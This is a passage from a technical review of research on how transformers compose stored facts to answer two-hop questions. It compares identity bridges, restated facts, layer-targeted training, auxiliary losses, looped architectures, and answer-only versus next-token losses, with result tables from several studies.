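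Their data are much simpler than the graphs in the other studies. Subjects, bridges and answers are separate groups of entities, and there are one to nine first-hop relations but only one second-hop relation. Venuto and Venuto object that every second-hop fact already appears in its second-hop role, but this is true only in the sense that bridge entities and the second-hop relation have no other role. The main training set contains no composed examples, so every test question is an OO question by the definitions used here.

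With one first-hop relation, models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma answered nearly all the two-hop questions. Their accuracy, like GPT-2's, fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine. When Lin and colleagues kept identity bridges for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy closely matched the share of entities that had them. Like restated facts, identity bridges seem to help only with the entities that have them.

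### Why the identity bridge can produce a shortcut

Lin and colleagues explain the success with a one-layer model that is simple enough to analyze exactly. Each input token adds a fixed score to every possible answer, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. The scores form a matrix with one row per input token. Many matrices fit the training data, and gradient descent favors the one with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This norm tends to be smaller when the rows are multiples of one another.

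The next table covers the case with one relation per hop (friend and birthplace). It shows how much each name favors Delia over other people and Ashford over other towns. The values come from a construction in the proof.

| Input token | Advantage for Delia | Advantage for Ashford |
|---|---|---|
| Delia | 2 | 1 |
| Marcus | 1 | s |

The fact about Delia's birthplace requires her token to favor Ashford by at least 1. In the identity bridge, her token appears alone, and "Delia" must beat "Ashford" by another 1, for a total of 2. The friendship fact requires Marcus's token to favor Delia by at least 1. No training example determines s, the link from Marcus to Ashford.

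If s is 0, the nuclear norm of this matrix is √8, about 2.83. If s is 0.5, Marcus's row is half of Delia's and the norm falls to 2.5. Training therefore gives Marcus a link to Ashford that no example contained. In the two-hop question, the word "birthplace" raises the scores of all towns, and the link puts Ashford ahead of the others.

Lin and colleagues prove that with enough entities, the right answer scores highest on every two-hop question of this kind. They also prove that without identity bridges, a wrong answer always scores higher than the right one, because a link from Marcus to Ashford then doesn't reduce the norm. Both proofs use an assumption that makes the best matrix unique.

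The simple model takes a shortcut by connecting Marcus with Ashford directly, without looking up his friend. Lin and colleagues conclude that standard GPT-2 models also tend to use this shortcut, since their scores and accuracy follow those of the simple model. The shortcut also explains the decline with more relations. If Marcus's friend and his neighbor come from different towns, Marcus is linked to both, and the model cannot reliably pick the right one using a fixed score for the word "friend".

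Stronger weight decay or smaller initial parameters recovered much of the lost accuracy. In those models, the hidden state after "Marcus, friend" moved closer to the one for Delia, and this happened before two-hop accuracy rose during training. These models may really have represented the bridge, but the evidence is thin because one of the main comparisons is a two-dimensional plot of six samples per setting.

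### Evidence from pretrained models

Lin and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in pretrained models. They fine-tuned several on single facts from TwoHopFact, a set of questions about real entities, and then left the first relation out of the question. For example, they prompted a model for the birthplace of a novel's author with the novel's title and "was born in the city of", without mentioning the author. The probability of the correct answer rose clearly for questions the model had learned to answer during fine-tuning, but only slightly for those it still got wrong.

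They take this as a sign that correct answers depend on a direct link between the novel and the city. But a model that first identifies the author could behave the same way, because novels have no birthplace and the author is the obvious person to infer from such a prompt.

They did not train these models on identity bridges. They argue that pretraining already provides something equivalent, because checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 could reliably repeat a bridge entity's name on request. If so, that ability is not enough for a model to combine facts. Llama 3 8B can presumably repeat the name "Hay" too, yet Balesni, Korbak and Evans found that it could not combine separately taught facts about Russ and Hay.

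In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added identity bridges, sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the fine-tuning data of a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B. They tested the reversal curse rather than two-hop questions. The model learned the husbands of 100 women and then had to name each man's wife. Adding the identity bridges did not help at all.

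Accuracy reached about 50% when they replaced that sentence with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated the original facts six times. But the new sentence is a composed example. Its first hop goes from Alice to her husband Bob, who isn't named, and its second hop uses the fact being tested, that Bob's wife is Alice. So the plain identity bridge failed in natural language, and the version that worked included the kind of composed example that identity bridges should make unnecessary.

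The method was also sensitive to details that do not arise in an artificial language. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers, but 10% when they were three tokens long. Accuracy was 55% with the best weight decay setting and 12% with the lowest.

### A proof of necessity and its assumptions

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) prove that a small transformer-like model cannot answer two-hop questions without identity bridges. They treat such questions as a form of analogy. A model that learns that chairs and sofas are both for resting, and that sofas are furniture, may conclude that chairs are furniture. In the same way, "Marcus, friend" and an identity bridge for Delia both have the answer "Delia". Training on both gives Marcus and Delia nearly identical internal features, so whatever the model learns about Delia, including her birthplace, carries over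 to Marcus.

With identity bridges, the model at some point in training answers every two-hop question correctly. Without them, its accuracy stays at chance (1/N for N chains), and the features of Marcus and Delia remain nearly unrelated. Xu and colleagues found the same contrast in GPT-2, which scored 99.7% with identity bridges and 0% without them.

The proof makes several simplifying assumptions:

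- The model has one attention layer and one linear layer, and the attention layer finishes training before the linear layer starts.
- All tokens begin with unrelated embeddings, in a space with very many dimensions.
- There is one relation for each hop, and training repeats the first-hop facts and identity bridges more often than the second-hop facts.
- The test question leaves out the first relation.

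The most important assumption is the last one, that the model sees only "Marcus, birthplace" and counts as correct if it answers "Ashford". In ordinary data Marcus has his own birthplace, so the right answer would be Benton. The proof therefore shows that identity bridges are necessary for one particular shortcut when training contains only single facts. It does not show that composition requires them, and Venuto and Venuto's model answered OO questions without them.

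In the experiments on analogies, GPT-2 drew the right conclusion every time when it learned what two entities had in common before it learned the further fact about one of them. When it learned part of the shared property last, it succeeded only 0.7% of the time. That part corresponds to the identity bridges in the two-hop version, so adding the bridges after the model has learned the facts may not work, though Xu and colleagues tested the order only on analogies.

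Identity bridges failed in Venuto and Venuto's harder setting. They trained a model on single facts and identity bridges from the 200-entity graph, where any of the 20 relations can serve as either hop, and removed all composed examples. The model learned its training data almost perfectly but answered no two-hop questions, whether the facts were in-distribution or out-of-distribution. This matches the decline Lin and colleagues saw with only nine relations. Venuto and Venuto describe their test as an adaptation of the method, not an exact replication. They also did not combine identity bridges with composed examples, so the bridges might still help in a more ordinary training mixture.

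### Whether composed exposure is necessary

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* concludes that a model can combine facts about a person only if pretraining included composed text about that person. None of the nine formats in the experiment used placeholders or identity bridges. The other results differ in whether the tested entities appeared in any composed examples, so they must be compared with this claim carefully.

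| Training method | Composed examples cover | Tested entities appear in them | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine text formats, Karmim and colleagues | Half of the people | No | At most 2% |
| Restated facts, Venuto and Venuto | ID facts | Yes, through other facts | 100% on the small graph |
| Identity bridges, Lin and colleagues | Nothing | No | Near 100% with one relation, lower with more |
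| Identity bridges, Venuto and Venuto | Nothing | No | 0% |

Venuto and Venuto disprove the stricter claim that every fact needs a composed example, but not the claim about people. Each entity in their graph has 20 facts, of which only one on average is OOD, so composed examples about the other 19 give the model plenty of practice in starting a lookup from that entity. Karmim and colleagues withheld this practice for half of their people. The experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on OOD facts also doesn't disprove the claim about people, for the same reason.

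The experiments by Lin and colleagues contradict the literal claim about people, since their models answered two-hop questions without training on any composed examples. But if those models used a shortcut that fails as the number of relations grows, the results are poor evidence that models can learn to combine facts without such examples.

A better counterexample is the looped transformer from Fu and colleagues, which scored only 8.3% on the graph without composed examples. Between the two loops, they then mixed the hidden state about equally with the input embedding of the entity the model was already predicting there. Accuracy on that graph rose to nearly 100% without further training. The model had evidently learned a general way to combine facts, and it failed on new entities mainly because the second loop received Delia in an unfamiliar form.

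Some architectures and tasks therefore do not require composed exposure. However, no change to the training text has yet enabled a standard transformer to combine facts about entities that appear in no composed example, except in tasks simple enough for a shortcut.

### Natural language, pretrained models and longer chains

Nobody has tested restated facts in natural language, where the second hop has no fixed position. For example, "Where was Marcus's friend born?" and "In which town was the friend of Marcus Halloway born?" would need different numbers of placeholders. Many current models, including the Llama family, also encode the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions. Putting a placeholder before "Delia, birthplace" doesn't change the distance between the two words, so such a model may process the restated fact in almost the same way as the ordinary one.

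A shared sentence pattern might replace a shared position, but the existing evidence is not encouraging. Karmim and colleagues' biographies state that Delia Crane was born in Ashford, and their composed text states that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford. The two sentences end the same way, and the biographies of unexposed people use the same kinds of sentence, but the model still could not combine facts about those people. This may be partly because the ratio of composed to single facts was low, at most 2. A fairer test would use natural sentences, a ratio closer to 12.6, and OOD facts about people who appear in other composed examples.

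Restated facts are also untested in pretrained models. These models have already learned most of their facts in the ordinary form, so a trainer would have to add the restated versions afterwards. The order effect in *Feature Resemblance* is a reason to check whether this works before restating many facts.

For longer chains, the method could require far fewer examples than training on composed questions would. A fact that has to serve as a third hop would need another restatement with two placeholders. In the graph with 200 entities, each additional hop would add 4,000 examples but multiply the number of possible questions by 20. It is unknown whether a model would learn from these restatements. When Lin and colleagues tried identity bridges with their one-layer model, it failed on three-hop questions until they added two-hop examples to its training data.

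## Training selected layers and choosing the loss

A trainer can also keep the text the same and change which layers learn from it, or which of the model's predictions count toward the loss. Two attempts to guide Llama 3 8B this way failed, but training only the upper layers of a small transformer let it use OOD facts as second hops. One looped model kept its ability to combine facts when only the answers counted toward the loss, but lost much of it when every token counted, as in ordinary language-model training.

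### Storing the two facts in order

A standard transformer can use two facts in one pass only if it finds the first in a lower layer than the second. Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested whether the wrong order explained why Llama 3 8B could not combine facts about Russ and Hay. They divided the training into three stages:

1. First-hop facts ("Russ is married to Hay"), changing only layers 0 to 12.
2. Second-hop facts ("Hay was born in Showing"), changing only layers 12 to 24.
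3. Two-hop questions with and without written reasoning, changing all layers.

They ran the whole sequence twice, because a model that trains on one kind of data at a time tends to forget the others. A control run used the same stages but trained all layers in every stage.

Direct answers about held-out chains did not improve. The loss on those answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also reduced single-fact recall, as well as accuracy when the model wrote out its reasoning.

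The order of the facts across layers was unlikely to be the whole problem. If fine-tuning spread facts evenly over the layers, the first fact would be stored in an earlier layer than the second in about half of all chains. Accuracy would then be around 50%, far above what the models achieved with ordinary fine-tuning.

The choice of layers may also have been wrong. Feng and colleagues found that a new fact worked as a second hop in OLMo-7b only if training could change the last eight of its 32 layers. Llama 3 8B also has 32 layers, and the second stage left the last eight frozen. If the two models are organized alike, the birthplaces were stored in layers too early to work as second hops.

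### Rewarding the model for finding the bridge

The ordinary loss rewards a correct answer however the model reaches it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans therefore added a second term that rewards the model for representing the bridge entity partway through the network:

loss = L_LM + c × L_aux

L_LM is the usual language-modeling loss, L_aux is the added term, and c sets its weight. The added term applies to one hidden state, h, which is the output of layer 10 at the last token of the words that describe the bridge. In "Where was Marcus's friend born?", that token is "friend". They tried several layers before choosing this one, and they tested two versions of the term:

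| | Logit-lens version | Embedding version |
|---|---|---|
| What h should do | Predict the bridge's name when passed to the output step | Point in the same direction as the input embedding of the bridge's name |
| L_aux | Cross-entropy between the prediction and the name | Minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors |
| Best c | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Result on held-out questions | Unstable, close to chance | Rapid overfitting, close to chance |

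Neither version improved direct answers. The paper reports that the added loss reached zero on the training questions, so the model had learned to represent those bridges at layer 10. It still represented the bridges in held-out questions poorly. Anyone who trains with such a term should compute it on held-out questions too, because it can be low on the training questions even when the model fails completely to generalize.

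The model could satisfy the added term by memorizing a bridge for each of the 450 demonstrated chains. It could store "At layer 10, Russ's spouse is Hay" as a new fact about Russ instead of reusing the marriage fact it already knows. Applying the term to single-fact questions about the held-out people as well might help. Those facts are already in the training data, and this would not reveal any two-hop answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans did not test this.

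They point to a different weakness in the term, which rewards the model for finding the bridge but not for using it. A better term might also reward the model when its final answer depends strongly on the bridge representation. This would require computing gradients of gradients, which is hard when training is spread over many processors.

### The form in which a pretrained model reads the bridge

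*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) suggests that the form of the bridge matters as well as its presence. The experiment used two-hop questions containing a description such as "the country of citizenship of" a person. It replaced one layer's hidden state at the last token of the description with the model's own representation of the correct country, taken from the neutral sentence "This is about [country]".

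The replacement raised the second-hop score from 3–6% to 20–26% without any training. Naming the country in the question gave 22–34%. The replacement worked in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B and layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B. It failed in late layers because the model had already begun using the bridge entity for the second hop.

Fine-tuning on a changed fact often did not put the new entity in this readable form. At layer 24, the bridge representation was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning. A model could therefore name Delia as Marcus's new friend but still give his previous friend's birthplace when asked where his friend was born.

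These results support the suggestion by Balesni, Korbak and Evans that a representation suited to outputting a name may not work as the start of another lookup. One tested version of the added loss pushes h toward an output, and the other pushes it toward a raw input embedding. The results also suggest a third version, which could push h toward the state the model forms in the same layer after reading the bridge's name.

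### Training the upper layers on hidden states

Zhang and colleagues left the first hop alone and trained the second. Their diagnosis was that the upper layers of their small transformer had never learned the OOD facts, so they taught the facts to those layers directly:

1. Train the model normally until it answers II and OI questions well, which took 3.5 million steps. By then it represents an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it.
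2. Continue normal training briefly, so that the next steps do not damage these abilities.
3. Collect hidden states at layer 5 from the composed training examples, covering every bridge entity and every second relation.
4. For each OOD fact, feed the states for its subject and relation into layer 6, and train layers 6 to 8 to give the object.
5. Repeat from step 2.

For example, the model may have seen "Delia was born in Ashford" only as a single fact. The trainer takes the state that represents Delia from a composed example about where Marcus's friend works, and the state for "birthplace" from an example about somebody else. Layers 6 to 8 then learn to produce "Ashford" from these two states. The training data has no composed example about where Marcus's friend was born.

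Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially from near zero. The extra training took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, but it depends on the 263 hours of normal training before it. It also needs a hidden state for each subject from a composed example, so as described it cannot work for people who appear in no composed examples.

The form of the input matters here too. In two other experiments, Zhang and colleagues fed facts into the upper layers as ordinary token embeddings. The table compares the results with those from normal training and from their looped model.

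| Training | IO | OI | OO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Almost 0% | Over 80% | Almost 0% |
| Normal, plus all single facts fed to the upper four layers as embeddings | Nearly 100% | 6% | 4% |
| Single facts taught to the lower and upper four layers separately | High | 25% | 15% |
| Looped | 97% | 97% | 84% |

Feeding in embeddings taught the upper layers the OOD facts, as the IO score shows, but accuracy on OI questions collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on the same facts in two forms kept the model from representing an entity consistently when an OOD fact led to it. Training the two halves of the network separately reduced this problem but did not remove it.

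*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) applies the idea of a second copy to model editing, which changes a stored fact by altering the weights directly. It computes the same edit separately for several feed-forward layers, then loads all the edited layers into the model. The model can then use the copy in a lower layer when the edited fact is the first hop of a question, and the copy in a higher layer when it is the second.

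### Why training the second hop may work when supervising the first does not

The added loss trained Llama 3 8B only on the step from Russ to Hay, so it did not train the model to find Hay's birthplace from an internal representation of her. Storing birthplaces in layers 12 to 24 moved the second fact to higher layers, but Hay's name was in the input whenever the model trained on that fact. Zhang and colleagues trained the second hop directly, starting from the kind of internal state that the first hop produces.

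The comparison is limited because their model already had a reliable first hop. It had trained for millions of steps with a much higher composed-to-single ratio, whereas Llama 3 8B trained for one pass through its data, or about 4,300 updates in the unstaged runs. Llama's poor results on the added loss suggest that its first hop did not generalize either, at least not by layer 10. Training its upper layers on hidden states might therefore achieve little until the first hop improves.

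Before training on the second hop, a trainer can check the first with the entity-patching test that Zhang and colleagues used. If the model's correct answers usually stay correct after the swap, the first hop is probably good enough to make that training worthwhile.

### Looped models as a comparison

Looping removes the need for a second copy of each fact, and training took Zhang and colleagues 87 hours, about a third of the time for normal training. Their looped model built from Llama's components scored 83% on IO questions and 54% on OO questions. On real facts from Wikidata written in natural language, the two looped designs scored 74–79% and 62–66%. A looped model with only four layers in total scored about 10% on OO questions, so depth still mattered. The main drawback is having to change the architecture.

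The loss affects how early a fact becomes readable in a looped model. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented biographies in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* When the loss applied only after the last loop, facts became readable gradually, and later if the model stored more of them. Nearly all the information was readable after the first loop when the loss applied after every loop, with a separate output step for each. This could leave more loops for later hops, but the researchers tested this loss only on single facts.

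### Two losses on one sentence

Zhang and Chen point out that controlled studies of two-hop questions, including those by Wang, Ye, Fu and their colleagues, use an answer-only loss. Language models instead train with a next-token loss, which counts the prediction of every token. To compare the two, they wrote facts as short sentences such as "Marcus 's friend 's birthplace is Ashford ." The model makes seven predictions in this sentence:

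| Text so far | Next token | Do the facts and format determine it? | Counts in answer-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | 's | Yes | No |
| Marcus 's | friend | No | No |
| Marcus 's friend | 's | No, "is" could follow | No |
| Marcus 's friend 's | birthplace | No | No |
| Marcus 's friend 's birthplace | is | Yes | No |
| Marcus 's friend 's birthplace is | Ashford | Yes | Yes |
| Marcus 's friend 's birthplace is Ashford | . | Yes | No |

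The answer-only loss lets the model use the earlier positions to work out the answer. The next-token loss also trains the model to predict the next token at each of those positions. At the second "'s", for instance, the model could usefully represent Delia, but the loss trains it to predict "birthplace".

The experiment used the two-graph design, so OOD accuracy is accuracy on questions about the graph without composed examples. A standard transformer, an ordinary looped model and DiscoLoop (the looped design by Fu and colleagues) never exceeded 1.2% OOD accuracy under either loss.

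The choice of loss greatly affected accuracy on new questions about the graph with composed examples. The table gives this accuracy at the end of training.

| Model | Composed examples per fact | Answer-only loss | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2 | 10% | 4% |
| Standard transformer | 4 | 74% | 30% |
| Ordinary looped model | 2 | 20% | 3% |
| Ordinary looped model | 4 | 100% | 15% |

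Ordinary language-model training may therefore need far more composed examples than training with an answer-only loss. Doubling the number of examples helped little on the other graph. OOD accuracy for these two models never exceeded 7.2%.

### A success that fades

Zhang and Chen then built a looped model called Baton, which runs four layers twice. Between runs, it writes the token embedding of the predicted bridge into an extra slot, which the second run can read almost as if the sentence had named Delia. In the most stable version, Baton-Q0, this prediction comes from a separate set of hidden states. The loss doesn't give these states targets of their own, so they can represent the bridge.

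With the answer-only loss, Baton-Q0 reached an average OOD accuracy of 99% and stayed there in all six runs. With the next-token loss, its average accuracy peaked at 78% and ended at 49%, with individual runs ending between 14% and 86%.

A simpler version, Baton-H, uses its ordinary hidden states to predict the bridge. It reached 100% accuracy with the answer-only loss and 0% with the next-token loss. When Zhang and Chen removed only the second relation ("birthplace" in the example) from the targets in each composed sentence, accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell to 6%.

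Zhang and Chen's results for DiscoLoop conflict with those of Fu and colleagues, who reported nearly perfect OOD accuracy with an answer-only loss. DiscoLoop also passes the embedding of its predicted token into the next loop, but at every position, including the answer position. In 32 runs, the model memorized the training answers in the first loop and copied them in the second. When Zhang and Chen stopped passing the embedding at the answer position, OOD accuracy rose to 97% and 100% in two runs. They could not determine why the original runs had avoided the problem, because Fu and colleagues' paper omits some training settings.

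### What the extra targets do to the gradient

To find out why the next-token loss hurts, Zhang and Chen split its gradient into three parts. For one prediction, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is q − e, where q holds the model's probabilities and e is 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 for all others. They write it as

q − e = (q − r) + (r − t) + (t − e)

Here t holds the frequency with which each token follows this text in the training data. The reference r treats all entities alike. After "Marcus 's friend 's", it gives the same probability to every relation that Delia has.

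Suppose Delia has ten relations, but the training data continue this text only with "birthplace" and "employer", once each. For "birthplace", r is 0.1 and t is 0.5. If the model currently gives it a probability of 0.3 and the next token is "birthplace", then

0.3 − 1 = (0.3 − 0.1) + (0.1 − 0.5) + (0.5 − 1)

The first part moves the model toward the general pattern. The second moves it toward memorizing which questions the training set contains. The third is noise from training on one example at a time and averages to zero over the data.

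Replacing the observed token with the training frequencies removes the noise. Using the reference instead also removes the push toward memorization. Zhang and Chen did this at the three positions where the facts don't determine the next token, and left all other targets unchanged.

| Targets at the three open positions | Average peak OOD accuracy | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The token that follows | 78% | 49% |
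| Training frequencies | 93% | 73% |
| Reference | 93% | 58% |
| None, and no other targets except the answer | 99% | 99% |

Switching to the reference targets raised peak accuracy to 93%, but accuracy still declined afterward, so noise and memorization cannot be the whole cause. Also removing the target for the second relation kept accuracy at 99–100% in every run, while the same removal with ordinary targets left it at 61%. These changes are diagnostic tools, because the exact reference targets are available only when the data generator is known.

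The decline happens in the second hop. At the end of training, the model still recalled every individual fact about the graph that had no composed examples. In 17 of 18 runs with the three kinds of next-token target, it also identified the correct bridge for at least 86% of the questions. Supplying the correct bridge by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 points. Zhang and Chen do not know how the extra targets damage the second hop. Turning off weight decay, freezing the learning rate or changing another optimizer setting late in training did not reliably prevent the decline.

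### Choosing a loss and a checkpoint

A trainer should measure OOD accuracy throughout training, because it can fall while other scores are perfect. In four runs of Baton-Q0 with the next-token loss, accuracy on new questions about the graph with composed examples ended at 100%, but OOD accuracy had dropped from an average peak of 80% to 52%.

Saving regular checkpoints and selecting the best one recovers much of the accuracy lost by the end of training. Zhang and Chen chose the best checkpoint of each run using half of the OOD questions and tested it on the other half. Across the six Baton-Q0 runs, the chosen checkpoints averaged 81%, compared with 49% at the end of training. The questions used to choose a checkpoint need to be separate from the test questions, since picking a checkpoint by its test score would overstate the result.

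In fine-tuning on questions and answers, a trainer can compute the loss on the answers alone, but this doesn't guarantee stable accuracy. When Baton-Q0 used rotary position embeddings, the kind in Llama models, its OOD accuracy fell to an average of 82% even with the answer-only loss. In pretraining, the model has to learn to predict all the text, so a method that worked with an answer-only loss needs a new test with the next-token loss before anyone relies on it. These results come from small models and one sentence format, and nobody knows whether the same decline occurs in large language models.
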